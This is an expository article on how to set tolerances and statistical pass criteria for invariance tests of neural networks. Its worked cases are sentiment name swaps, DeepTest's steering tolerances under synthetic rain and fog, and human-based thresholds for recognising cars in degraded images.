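# Tolerances and statistical confidence in invariance tests of neural network outputs

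## What an invariance test measures and what a pass can show

An invariance test checks a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples. The tester changes something in the input that should make no difference, such as rain on a car's camera lens or the gender of a patient in a medical record, and looks at whether the output changes. The method descends from metamorphic testing, a technique for software whose correct output nobody knows in advance. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that metamorphic testing checks a relation between the outputs of several related runs, instead of comparing one output with a right answer. In an invariance test, the outputs should be the same. Nobody has to label any data, but the tester still has to decide how close the outputs must be, and how many inputs to try before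 a pass means much.

A sentiment classifier labels a message positive, negative or neutral. If a traveller tweets that the airport agents were horrendous but that Sharon was a saviour, replacing "Sharon" with "Erin" should not change the label. The two versions form a counterfactual pair, meaning two inputs that differ only in the attribute being tested, here the name. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran this test on airline tweets as part of CheckList, their toolkit of behavioural tests for language software. Microsoft's commercial classifier failed on 2.4% of the name swaps, Amazon's on 9.1% and Google's on 15.1%.

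According to a footnote in the study, a pair counts as failed only if the label changes and the probability also moves by more than 0.1. The footnote gives no reason for this tolerance. For the study's two research models, a probability of positive sentiment between 1/3 and 2/3 counted as neutral. A swap that moves the probability from 0.62 to 0.70 therefore changes the label from neutral to positive but still passes, because the shift is only 0.08. A swap that moves it from 0.70 to 0.99 also passes, because the label stays positive.

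### Why the outputs need not match exactly

An invariance test needs some tolerance because scores are continuous, and almost any edit will change them at least slightly. If the tester required exact equality, practically every model would fail on the first pair, and the results would not separate good models from bad ones.

Many systems also give different outputs for the same input. Language models often pick words at random from a list of likely ones. Even with that randomness switched off, the same prompt can produce different text, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces this to rounding. The hardware adds numbers in a different order depending on which other requests it is processing at the same time, which changes the last digits and flips the top choice when two options nearly tie. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that this variation is negligible for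 probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. In *When the Top Answer Decides*, Havinga (2026) sent each of 9,450 requests twice to Jev, a commercial model that answers yes/no and multiple-choice questions for other software, and the top answer changed for 135 of them. A tester needs to know this noise floor, the number of flips when the input stays the same, before concluding that the attribute caused any flips.

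The right answer is also often a range. For "The food is not poor", Ribeiro and colleagues accept either positive or neutral. Sometimes the edit changes the meaning, so the output should change too. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) points out that comparing a man to Hitler should get a very different score from comparing him to Gandhi. In *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025), Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues changed "The traffic is heavy" to "She thinks the traffic is heavy", saw the label go from negative to neutral, and suspected gender stereotyping. But the edit adds a speaker as well as a gender, and a report of somebody's opinion is arguably more neutral than the bare complaint. A proper counterfactual pair would have compared "He thinks" with "She thinks". *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language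 Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) found a high rate of false alarms, some of them from edits that changed too much to justify expecting the same answer.

### Three weaker requirements

Here f(x) is the score of an input x, x′ is the changed copy, and y(x) is the label, which the system assigns by comparing the score with a threshold. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines the strict requirement that f(x) = f(x′) for all pairs, except on a set of pairs with probability zero. Testers relax this requirement in three ways.

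Bounded output change keeps the comparison pair by pair and allows a small gap:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every pair.

*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) includes an allowance ε of this kind in its definition of fairness for swaps of identity words, such as "straight" for "gay".

Label stability ignores the score and counts decisions. Over n pairs,

flip rate = (number of pairs with y(x) ≠ y(x′)) / n,

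and the requirement is that the true flip rate, over all the inputs the system will meet, stays below a stated limit.

Score-distribution equivalence gives up the pairing. The tester gathers all the scores from before the change into one distribution F and all the scores from after it into another, F′, and requires

W(F, F′) ≤ δ,

where W measures the distance between the two. *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (2019) uses the Wasserstein-1 distance. With equally many scores on both sides it is simple to compute: sort both lists and average the gaps between scores of the same rank. Comparing distributions suits systems that sample their outputs, where one pair says little, and *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) compares whole groups of sampled texts for that reason.

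Only one implication holds among these requirements. If no score moves by more than ε, the average gap between paired scores is at most ε. Sorting the two lists cannot increase that average, so the distributions also lie within ε of each other.

A label can change even when the change in score stays within a set bound. Prabhakaran and colleagues fed a toxicity model the words "I hate" followed by a celebrity's name. It gave 0.90 for Justin Timberlake, 0.80 for Katy Perry, 0.74 for Taylor Swift and 0.69 for Rihanna. A forum that deletes everything above 0.75 would remove the remark about Perry and keep the one about Swift, although their scores differ by only 0.06. The bound does limit how often labels flip. A label can flip only if the original score lies within ε of the threshold, so the flip rate cannot exceed the share of inputs in that band. That share can be large. Swapping names in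 real comments produced toxicity scores with a standard deviation of only about 0.02 per sentence, yet Prabhakaran and colleagues estimate that roughly 10 to 40% of the sentences labelled toxic could change label, depending on the threshold.

Stable labels do not guarantee stable scores. A score can rise from 0.55 to 0.99 without crossing a threshold of 0.5, which matters if other software ranks people by score. Matching distributions guarantee neither stable scores nor stable labels. If two reviews with scores of 0.2 and 0.8 swap scores, the distribution stays the same but both labels flip. Veitch and colleagues make the same point formally, that equality of distributions is weaker than invariance for each input.

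Flips can cancel out in the totals. Suppose a name swap flips 100 labels out of 1,000, 50 from positive to negative and 50 from negative to positive. The number of positive labels stays the same. If half the flips in each direction correct a mistake and half create one, accuracy also stays the same, and a tester who looks only at totals would not detect the flips.

Real systems come close to this. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, gave language models short descriptions of emergency patients and asked for an urgency level from 1 to 5. When they changed only the patient's gender and pronouns, Gemini-3-Flash changed the level in 1,799 of 9,346 pairs, or 19.2%. Among these flips, the woman was rated less urgent as often as the man. In their main experiment, which also swapped first names, Mistral-Small-3.2 flipped on 12.7% of pairs, but the shares of women and men it placed in the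 two most urgent levels differed by 0.2 percentage points. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, found an extreme example by changing the model instead of the input. On 198 exam questions, a compressed copy got 34 wrong that the original had answered correctly and 34 right that the original had missed, so their accuracies were identical.

The flip rate also doesn't measure the direction of the flips. DeepSeek-V3.1 flipped on 12.0% of Young and Matthews's pairs, close to Mistral's rate, but its flips put the woman at a disadvantage 2.15 times as often as the man.

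### Difference tests and equivalence tests

A tester sees only the flips in a sample, not the true flip rate, and can argue from the sample in two opposite ways.

In a difference test, the tester assumes that the change has no effect and looks for evidence against that assumption. If the evidence is strong enough, the difference is called "significant". Otherwise, the tester has learned very little, because a small sample can easily miss a real effect. If a system's true flip rate is 5%, ten pairs will show no flips about 60% of the time, and a single pair will show none 95% of the time. Very large samples have the reverse problem. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study with more than 11,000 paired trials, notes that at such sizes even an effect far too small to matter comes out as significant.

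A difference test can also measure the wrong quantity. McNemar's test, a standard choice for paired yes/no results, compares the number of flips in one direction with the number in the other. On Singh's 198 questions it found no evidence of a difference (p = 1.0) because the two numbers were nearly equal, even though a third of the questions had changed between right and wrong.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The tester assumes that the effect is at least as large as some margin, and passes the system only on evidence that the effect is smaller. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) traces the method to drug regulation, where the maker of a generic drug must show that its uptake in the body stays within set limits of the original's. For an effect Δ that can be positive or negative and a margin δ,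 the usual procedure is a pair of one-sided tests, one against Δ ≤ −δ and one against Δ ≥ δ. If each runs at the 5% level, the system passes exactly when the 90% confidence interval for Δ lies between −δ and δ. A flip rate cannot be negative, so the tester needs only the test against Δ ≥ δ.

The margin is the largest effect that still counts as a pass, and the tester has to set it before seeing the data. An upper confidence bound is a value, computed from the sample, that the true rate should not exceed. The confidence level, commonly 95%, is how often bounds computed this way would hold over many repeated samples. When Young and Matthews sent identical descriptions to Gemini-3-Flash twice, 2 of 499 levels (0.4%) changed, with a 95% interval reaching up to 1.4%. The model therefore passes this check with a margin of 2% but not with a margin of 1%, although the observed rate is well below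 1%.

Power is the chance that a difference test detects a real effect, or that an equivalence test passes a system whose true difference is within the tolerance. It is easy to overestimate. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), a study of how names and framing affect language models' decisions, states that 50 cases give 80% power to detect flip rates of 10% or more. That figure depends on the baseline rate the tester chooses. Against the 5% that the study treats as noise, 50 cases would detect a true rate of 10% only about 38% of the time.

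Low power makes an equivalence test more likely to fail systems that are equivalent. Knopov and Shvai re-examined a comparison of two training methods, with two training runs each, that had failed to show equivalence within 0.01 on a score of detection quality. The comparison had about a 3% chance of showing equivalence. Even if the methods were identical, 80% power would have required twelve runs of each. A failed equivalence test therefore doesn't prove a difference, just as a failure to find a difference doesn't prove invariance.

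Studies in at least one neighbouring field, model compression, rarely fix a margin in advance. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed language model was as good as its original, and none had done so. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* instead reports the tightest margin its data would support. This reflects the evidence honestly, but someone still has to decide whether that margin is tight enough.

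### Four choices for the tester

An invariance test first needs a tolerance. *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* (2026) proves that, for scientific software, tightening the tolerance flags more correct programs while loosening it misses more faulty ones. No statistical method can determine which of those errors is preferable. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) sorts deviations into minor, small, moderate and large, counts only the moderate and large ones as violations, and recommends that experts in the application set the boundaries.

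The result also depends on how many pairs are tested and which ones. Racharak and colleagues used 50 messages for their sentiment tests. In one set of gender edits, GPT-4o's label stayed the same for 43 messages and Gemini 2.0 Flash's for 45, but the paper reports no confidence intervals. The 95% interval for GPT-4o's failure rate runs from about 7% to 26%, which is too wide to rank the two models. A large sample can also mislead if its mix of cases is unrepresentative. Young and Matthews balanced their sample across urgency levels, so 16.8% of the patients were in the most urgent class, compared with 5.9% in the hospital's records. Their flip rates therefore describe the balanced sample rather than the hospital's usual mix of patients.

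The tester must also define the family of tests by choosing which attributes to change and in how many ways. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) signalled race to language models through up to eight cues. In GPT-5.2's medical answers, the ratio of outcomes for Black and white people ranged from 0.993 to 1.077 depending on the cue, so a pass with one cue applies only to that cue. Adding tests widens the coverage but also raises the chance that at least one fails by luck, which the tester has to correct for.

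The pass mark comes last. It is the result that a system must reach before anyone relies on it. CheckList has a tolerance for the single pair but no pass mark, so Ribeiro and colleagues report failure rates of 2.4% and 15.1% without judging whether they are acceptable. Young and Matthews set a pass mark in advance, a flip rate of 5%, because they reasoned that anything lower could be chance variation. All five of their models exceeded it, with rates from 9.9% to 43.8%. But the repeat run on Gemini-3-Flash put chance variation at 1.4% or less, so a model could have passed with over three times as many flips as chance would explain. The 5% mark is also unrelated to the number of wrongly ranked patients a hospital could accept. A pass mark based on that number has to start from a hazard target, the highest rate of dangerous errors that the hospital's safety argument allows.

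## Steering angles in synthetic rain and fog: a tolerance taken from the model's own error

A network that steers a car outputs an angle, so the tolerance is a number of degrees. One way to choose it is to measure how far the network's angle usually strays from a human driver's, and to allow a small multiple of that error when the weather changes. *DeepTest* (Tian, Pei and colleagues, 2017), an early automated test of driving networks, used this method.

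Tian and colleagues tested three networks, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which had come second, third and sixth in a competition held by the online school Udacity. Each network receives images from a camera facing the road and returns a steering angle. The competition's data came from a human driver, whose steering angle serves as the label for each frame. Tian and colleagues edited the frames in nine ways. Seven were simple: changing the brightness or contrast, blurring, shifting, scaling, shearing and rotating. They added rain and fog by layering Photoshop filters over the frame.

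### Comparing the edited frame with the label

Tian and colleagues do not demand identical angles before and after the edit, because a frame usually has no single correct angle and a car can safely tolerate small variations. To balance false alarms against missed faults, they require instead that

(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ × MSE,

where θ̂ is the human driver's angle and θₜ is the network's angle on the edited frame. MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original frames: the average of the squared gaps between its angles and the human's. The tester picks λ, and a larger λ means a wider tolerance.

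The left-hand side does not include the network's angle on the original frame, so the relation mixes how wrong the network is with how much the edit changed its output. Suppose the tolerance is 3.4 degrees and the human drove straight ahead. A network that steers 4 degrees left on both the clear frame and the rainy one fails, even though the rain did not change its output. If it instead steers 3 degrees left on the clear frame and 3 degrees right in the rain, it passes, despite a change of 6 degrees.

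Some unedited frames would fail too. The MSE is the average of the squared errors, so fewer than one frame in λ can have a squared error above λ times the MSE. At λ = 5, nearly 20% of frames could still fail. The published counts don't include a figure for unedited frames, so a reader can't subtract these failures from the violations in rain and fog.

### How many degrees the tolerance allows

The paper lists an "MSE" of 0.06 for Chauffeur, on a scale where 1 stands for 25 degrees, but this figure is almost certainly the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the MSE. Udacity ranked its competitors by RMSE. Oinar and Kim (2022), in *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction*, give Rambo's RMSE as 0.056, which rounds to the 0.06 that Tian and colleagues print as Rambo's reported MSE. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their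 Online Testing?*, likewise list Chauffeur's reported RMSE as 0.058. The mislabeling probably began in the code released with the paper, ARiSE-Lab's *DeepTest*, where a function computes the RMSE and the script prints it as "mse".

The difference matters a great deal for the tolerance. With λ = 5:

- if 0.06 is a mean squared error, the tolerance is 25 × √(5 × 0.06) ≈ 13.7 degrees;
- if 0.06 is a root mean squared error, the tolerance is 25 × √5 × 0.06 ≈ 3.4 degrees.

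A tolerance of 13.7 degrees is more than half of the car's full steering range to one side. Applied correctly, the formula gives 3.4 degrees. Which tolerance Tian and colleagues used to count violations is less certain, because their formula uses an MSE and their table labels 0.06 as one. Anyone who repeats the test from the paper alone will probably get 13.7 degrees.

The factor of 25 is itself uncertain. Ul Haq and colleagues adopted it from *DeepTest* and could find no other source for the unit. ARiSE-Lab's script copies its labels from a field called "steering_wheel_angle" without rescaling them. If that field holds radians, a common unit in robotics software, the tolerance of 0.134 is 7.7 degrees at the steering wheel. *A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) takes a ratio of 14.4 to 1 between steering wheel and road wheels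 from the Udacity data, which would make the tolerance only about half a degree at the road wheels. The degrees below use *DeepTest*'s scale.

### False alarms and missed faults as the threshold moves

Tian and colleagues published their counts for every whole value of λ from 1 to 10, summed over the three networks. The table shows six of these values, with the tolerance in degrees calculated for Chauffeur.

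| λ | Tolerance if 0.06 is a root mean squared error | Tolerance if 0.06 is a mean squared error | Rain violations | Fog violations | Violations for simple edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5° | 6.1° | 6,133 | 9,018 | 23,391 |
| 2 | 2.1° | 8.7° | 2,650 | 6,503 | 6,778 |
| 3 | 2.6° | 10.6° | 1,483 | 5,452 | 2,414 |
| 5 | 3.4° | 13.7° | 741 | 4,448 | 330 |
| 7 | 4.0° | 16.2° | 287 | 3,732 | 89 |
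| 10 | 4.7° | 19.4° | 63 | 2,801 | 3 |

Rain violations fall by 99% over this range and fog violations by 69%. More than half of the rain violations disappear between λ = 1 and λ = 2, although that step widens the tolerance by only about 40%. Most rain violations are close to the tolerance limit, so the tester's choice of λ largely determines whether rain looks like a serious problem.

The fog count falls more slowly than the rain count as λ rises because of one network, Rambo. At λ = 5, Rambo accounts for 4,112 of the 4,448 fog violations and the other two networks for 336. Raising λ can only remove violations, so at least 2,465 of the 2,801 that remain at λ = 10 must be Rambo's. Rambo therefore fails in this fog at every tolerance in the table. Chauffeur's 650 rain violations at λ = 5 don't support an equally firm conclusion, because at most 63 of them remain at λ = 10.

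These tests don't show whether Rambo would fail in real fog. In *DeepRoad*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) object that the fog filter seems only to dim the image and mix in a smoke effect, and that the rain filter draws lines over a sharp picture, although real rain usually wets the lens and blurs the image. They argue that such images make it hard to know whether a wrong angle reveals a flaw in the network or in the test.

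At λ = 5 the paper reports 6,339 erroneous behaviours, counting those in the table and 820 from a search that combined several edits. (Its running text swaps the rain and fog counts, but its tables agree with each other.) Tian and colleagues checked these cases by hand and judged 130 of them, about 2%, to be false alarms in which the network's angle was safe. The rate is higher without the fog cases, at 96 of 1,891, or 5%. Among the simple edits, 27 of 330 were false alarms, or 8%. The researchers admit that this check is subjective and approximate.

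When λ rises from 1 to 5, 5,392 fewer rain cases count as violations, but the paper reports no hand check of the cases that passed, so the number of missed faults is unknown. Finding a sensible λ would require human judgements of both violations and passes. Deng and colleagues came closer to this by sampling 345 pairs of original and edited images, including both kinds, and asking 64 people with driving experience to rate how reasonable the network's response was, without telling them which pairs had failed. The drivers found most of the violations meaningful. But the sample also covered rules about slowing down for pedestrians and signs, so the result doesn't validate any particular tolerance for steering.

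### A worse network gets a wider tolerance

The tolerance grows in proportion to a network's own error, so it differs between the three networks. Tian and colleagues measured errors of 0.05 for Rambo, 0.06 for Chauffeur and 0.10 for Epoch. If these are root mean squared errors, then at λ = 5 Rambo may deviate by up to 2.8 degrees, Chauffeur by 3.4 and Epoch by 5.6. A deviation of 4 degrees in the rain would then count as a fault in Rambo and Chauffeur but not in Epoch.

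Epoch, the least accurate of the three models, has the fewest reported faults, with 393 against 1,092 for Chauffeur and 4,854 for Rambo. Epoch may be steadier, but it also had twice Rambo's tolerance, and we can't separate the two explanations using the published counts.

A network that steers straight ahead whatever the camera shows is perfectly invariant but useless. Its large error gives it a wide tolerance, so at λ = 5 it passes on more than 80% of frames. Any failures occur on the sharpest bends, in sunshine as much as in rain. Conversely, if a developer halves a network's error on clear roads and its deviations in rain don't change, the tolerance narrows and the number of reported faults rises or stays the same.

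The tolerance can depend on the software installation. Ul Haq and colleagues ran Chauffeur on the competition's test data and measured an error of 0.092 instead of the reported 0.058. They suspected that different versions of Python and its libraries caused the discrepancy. At λ = 5, the larger error would widen the tolerance from 3.2 to 5.1 degrees.

### The filter for edits that change the right answer

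For the seven simple edits, Tian and colleagues add a second condition. Rotating a frame by 30 degrees may change the angle that a good driver would choose, so a large deviation there need not be a fault. They therefore count violations only for edits that keep the network's average error near its original level:

|MSE(edit) − MSE| ≤ ε.

Here ε limits the change in average error, whereas in the previous section it was the limit on a single output. The table above uses ε = 0.03 for the simple edits, which gives 330 violations at λ = 5. The count falls to 95 at ε = 0.01 and rises to 641 at ε = 0.05.

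The average error can rise because the edit changed the correct steering angle or because the network handles the edited images poorly. The filter discards the edit in both cases. As a result, the count excludes edits that make the network steer badly on nearly every frame but includes edits that do so only occasionally.

Epoch's results in fog show how much the filter could hide. Tian and colleagues report an error of 0.10 on original frames and 0.18 in fog. Taken at face value, the rise of 0.08 exceeds every ε they tried, so the filter would have removed fog. They exempted rain and fog from it, reasoning soundly that weather shouldn't change the correct angle, but they applied it to the simple edits. Rambo shows no violations for contrast, rotation, scaling or shifting, which could mean that it steered steadily or that its error rose so much that the filter dropped those edits. A tester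 can avoid this ambiguity by deciding which edits preserve the right answer before looking at any outputs.

### What the tool was for

Tian and colleagues built *DeepTest* to find bugs, and they state that their techniques "do not provide any theoretical guarantees". Several of these objections matter less when the goal is to find bugs. An engineer wants a list of frames on which the network steers badly, and a wrong angle in fog belongs on that list whether or not the fog caused it. Comparing the output with the label, rather than with the output on the clear frame, also avoids reporting a fault in the rain when the network steers wrongly on the clear frame and correctly in the rain. A tolerance scaled to the network's usual error keeps ordinary mistakes off the list, so the unusual ones are easier to see.

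Tian and colleagues also used the edited frames to improve Epoch, retraining it with two thirds of the rain and fog frames added to its training data. On the remaining third, its error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. All the frames came from one recording and the split was random, so many test frames probably had near-copies in the training data. The gain could be smaller on an unfamiliar road.

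The counts can't show that a network is safe in rain. The paper doesn't state how many rain and fog frames each network received, so 741 violations could be a large or small share of them. The total is known for the search that combined edits (1,339 images), but that search selected images that activated new parts of the network, so they can't give a failure rate for ordinary driving.

### How later tests set the number

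Later studies of driving networks set the tolerance independently of the network's own error. Zhang and colleagues add snow and rain to images with a neural network trained on real footage, and count an original image and its altered version as inconsistent if their steering angles differ by more than a fixed bound. This is the bounded output change defined in the previous section, and it needs no labels. Comparing angles can also show that a network is almost perfectly invariant to a change. When Ul Haq and colleagues converted colour frames to monochrome, their networks' steering angles changed by no more than 0.006 degrees on average.

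Deng and colleagues use a fixed bound of 1.39 degrees. They took the 10 degrees at which Zhang and colleagues' settings began and scaled it down from a range of 180 degrees on each side to a range of 25. This makes the two studies comparable, but it does not show that 1.39 degrees is safe or that 1.5 would be dangerous.

Deng and colleagues' results show why accuracy is a poor guide to invariance. Their three networks had almost the same average error, between 2.65 and 2.73 degrees, with VGG16 slightly the most accurate. When the researchers replaced roadside buildings with trees, the steering angle moved by more than 1.39 degrees in 42% of 604 pairs for VGG16, in 1.5% for their version of Epoch and in none for ResNet101. The *DeepTest* formula with λ = 5 would have given all three networks a tolerance of at least 5.9 degrees.

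Prediction error is also a poor guide to driving. Codevilla (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, reports that a network with very low prediction error can drive catastrophically badly, while one with a fairly high error may drive well. Ul Haq and colleagues found part of the reason by testing three networks in 90 scenarios each, both on prepared images and steering a car in a simulator. They set a tolerance of 2.5 degrees for the average error, based on how far a car may safely drift from the centre of its lane. In 194 of the 270 cases, the average error on prepared images was within the tolerance, but in 150 of those 194 the car strayed about a metre or more from the centre when the network was steering.

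In one of these runs the error on every prepared image was below 1 degree, and the car still ended up more than 1.5 metres off. Each steering command affects the next camera image, so small errors can add up. A small deviation that is always in the same direction, as a steady effect of rain might be, could therefore do more harm than a larger one that alternates between left and right. A tolerance applied frame by frame would pass the more harmful deviation.

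## Recognising cars in degraded images: a tolerance taken from human performance

Before testing a network on frosted or blurred photographs, a tester must know how far an edit can go before the right answer changes. A car is still recognisable behind light frost but may not be behind heavy frost. *DeepTest* based this limit partly on the network under test, discarding edits that raised its average error. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) base it on human performance instead, requiring a vision network to be unaffected by any change that does not affect human viewers. The group first proposed this idea in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (2020).

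Hu and colleagues use the human data only to limit how strongly a tester may degrade the images. Separately, they allow no drop in the network's performance within that limit.

### Measuring the change in an image

The same edit does different things to different pictures. Brightening a dark street can reveal a car, while brightening a sunlit one can bleach it out. Hu and colleagues therefore measure the visible effect of an edit instead of its settings. They use Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), a formula that compares the edited image with the original and estimates how much of the visual information survives. The visual change is

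Δv = 1 − VIF,

so 0 means no loss and 1 means that nothing is left. They also set Δv to 0 if the edit improves the picture (a VIF above 1) or if another formula finds the edit invisible. In the paper's examples, a brightened car scores 0.507 and a heavily blurred one 0.985. The measure works for noise, blur and colour changes but not for geometric edits such as rotation.

### Preserving accuracy or preserving predictions

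Hu and colleagues state two requirements. Correctness-preservation needs labelled images and compares accuracy:

accuracy on images with Δv ≤ t_c ≥ accuracy on the originals.

Prediction-preservation needs no labels. It compares the share of images that keep their predicted label after the edit:

share kept with Δv ≤ t_p ≥ share kept under the mildest edits.

The test measures label stability, and the permitted flip rate is set by how often the network changes an image's label when the edit is barely visible. The mildest edits serve as the reference because unedited images always keep their labels, so using them would set an unreachable target of 100%. The limits t_c and t_p come from the human experiment.

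Neither requirement tests whether the network performs well. In the paper's example, ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, correctly classifies one of three original images and two of six brightened copies. Both accuracies are 33%, so it meets the accuracy requirement.

Opposite label flips can cancel out in the accuracy figure, but few can do so in Hu and colleagues' test. Its networks label each image as car or not car, and they get more than 99% of the originals right. With two labels, every flip turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. Accuracy after the edit and the share of labels kept can therefore differ by no more than the original error rate, which is under one percentage point.

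### What people recognised in a fifth of a second

About 2,000 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and the participant then chose "car" or "not car". The short exposure limits the brain's feedback processing, which makes the comparison with a network fairer. No participant saw two versions of the same photograph. Hu and colleagues tested eight kinds of edit with 1,000 image pairs each, and five people judged every image, which gave 40,000 judgements of edited images and 40,000 of originals.

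To find t_c for one kind of edit, the researchers sorted the pairs by visual change into equal bands on a scale from 0 to 1. After smoothing the results, they ran a one-sided binomial test in each band to check whether human accuracy was lower than on the original images. t_c is the point where the drop becomes statistically significant. They found t_p in the same way, using the share of human answers that did not change.

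The procedure as printed has two oddities. It returns the upper end of the band in which it finds the drop, so the range required of the network includes a band where human performance had already dropped. It also selects the first band with p ≥ 0.05. For an ordinary p-value, that would be the first band without a significant drop, which is the opposite of the stated aim.

| Edit | Limit for accuracy (t_c) | Limit for predictions (t_p) |
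|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

People could apparently still tell cars from other things when blur had removed nearly all the information that VIF measures. The paper's introduction presents the blurred car at 0.985 as easy for people, though ResNet50 misses it. That image lies just outside the limit.

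The paper gives brightness limits of 0.8 and 0.86 in its text, but 0.87 for both in its table. Rounding can't explain the 0.8, and a tester who used that figure would leave out some of the hardest images.

The limits also depend on the source of the images. The accuracy limit for frost is 0.61 for the small, blurry images in CIFAR-10, compared with 0.84 for the sharper photographs in ImageNet. Hu and colleagues therefore warn against applying a limit from one kind of image to another.

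### A pass rule that demands improvement

Hu and colleagues work through one case in full, ResNet50 under Gaussian noise. They drew 200 batches of 50 photographs and added noise up to the human limit. Accuracy fell from 99.53% to 99.08%, an estimated drop of 0.0045 with a standard deviation of 0.0061. The network passes if the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the drop is zero or less:

estimated drop + 1.645 × standard deviation ≤ 0.

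For ResNet50 the left-hand side is 0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 ≈ 0.0145. The data are compatible with a true drop of up to about 1.45 percentage points, so ResNet50 fails. It also fails on predictions, with a bound of about 0.0085.

To pass, a network would have to do *better* on the noisy images, by at least 1.645 standard deviations. A network unaffected by noise would pass by chance about 5% of the time. Testing more images doesn't raise that rate, because the smaller standard deviation reduces the required gain and the chance variation in the same proportion. ResNet50 couldn't pass even by chance, because with the same standard deviation it would need a gain of 1.0 point, which would take its accuracy to 100.5%.

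The problem comes from setting the margin to zero. An equivalence test then starts from the assumption that the network does no better on noisy images than on clean ones, and the network passes only if there is evidence that it does better. Medical statisticians call this a superiority test. It is the right test for comparing a new drug with a placebo, but a network that recognises cars doesn't need to do better on noisy images.

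### Non-inferiority: how much loss to accept

Drug regulators have a test for the claim that Hu and colleagues seem to have in mind. In a non-inferiority trial, as the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) explains, the sponsor fixes a margin M in advance and must show that the new drug is worse than the established one by less than M. The test is one-sided because a better drug is welcome. Applied to a network, the rule becomes

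estimated drop + 1.645 × standard deviation < M.

The table shows what different margins would do, using ResNet50's standard deviation and the normal approximation that Hu and colleagues use.

| Margin | Chance of passing with no true drop | Chance of passing with a true drop of 1 point | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5% | below 0.1% | fails |
| 1 point | 50% | 5% | fails |
| 1.5 points | 79% | 20% | passes |
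| 2 points | 95% | 50% | passes |

A two-point margin therefore reverses the verdict. The tightest margin the data would support, which is what *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* reports instead of a verdict, is about 1.45 points.

That figure is only as reliable as the standard deviation, which is hard to reproduce. With these accuracies, 10,000 independent pairs should give a standard error of about 0.0012, and a single batch of 50 about 0.017. The printed 0.0061 matches neither. The upper bound would be 0.6 points with a standard error of 0.0012 and 3.2 points with 0.017. ResNet50 therefore fails at a zero margin whichever standard error is right, but its result at a two-point margin depends on the correct value.

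A margin of two percentage points is common, but the reason for choosing it rarely has to do with harm. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that make decisions for other software, uses it because a test on 2,000 items can't detect differences much smaller than that, and recommends a smaller margin where a wrong action would have serious consequences. Müller, Bukkapatnam and colleagues (2026), in *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics*, used the same margin to test their company's detector of AI-generated speech. It was right for 97.9% of recordings of men and 98.7% of those of women. The 99% interval for the difference (men minus women), from −1.4 to −0.1 points, excludes zero but lies inside the margin, so the detector passed. The FDA's guidance describes the same outcome for drugs, which can be measurably worse than the treatment they are compared with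 and still count as "non-inferior".

Müller and colleagues defend their margin by citing three drug trials with wider ones, from 3.5 to 12 points. But those margins apply to outcomes such as recurrent blood clots, so they don't show how much loss is tolerable in speech detection. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) says the margin should be based on how much loss would be clinically acceptable. It advises against choosing an arbitrary margin because a trial of feasible size can meet it.

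By that standard, two points is too generous for ResNet50. Its error rate on clean images is 0.47%, so the margin would let that rate rise more than fivefold, to 2.47%. Even the observed drop in accuracy, less than half a point, nearly doubles the error rate. When accuracy is close to 100%, testers can see much more clearly what they are accepting if the margin is stated as a limit on errors.

### Thirteen networks and no passes

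None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues tested met either requirement with 95% confidence. They found this unsurprising, because nobody had trained the networks on the full range of degraded images. But nearly all of the networks would have failed under the pass rule even if the edits had done no harm. ANT_SIN, one of the ImageNet networks, failed on frost even though it beat its target in the sample. It kept 99.27% of its labels across the whole tolerated range, compared with 99.0% under the mildest frost.

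The single verdict also covers very different results. The networks lost between 0.1 and 0.5 points of accuracy on ImageNet photographs and between 0.8 and 8 points on CIFAR-10 images. The size of the loss is more informative than the verdict, and Hu and colleagues use it to rank the networks. Their rankings often differ from those of ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, benchmarks that apply each edit at five preset strengths and so cover the human range unevenly.

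They also cite two networks as evidence that checking predictions reveals faults that accuracy misses, but neither example is convincing. Under Gaussian noise, resnext101_a+d lost the least accuracy of six networks but came fifth on predictions, even though it kept 99.7% of its labels, more than any of the others. It ranked low because it kept 99.8% under the mildest noise, which gave it the highest target. If that target is based on the mildest 5% of 10,000 pairs, as the method suggests, one more changed label among those 500 would have moved the network from fifth place to first.

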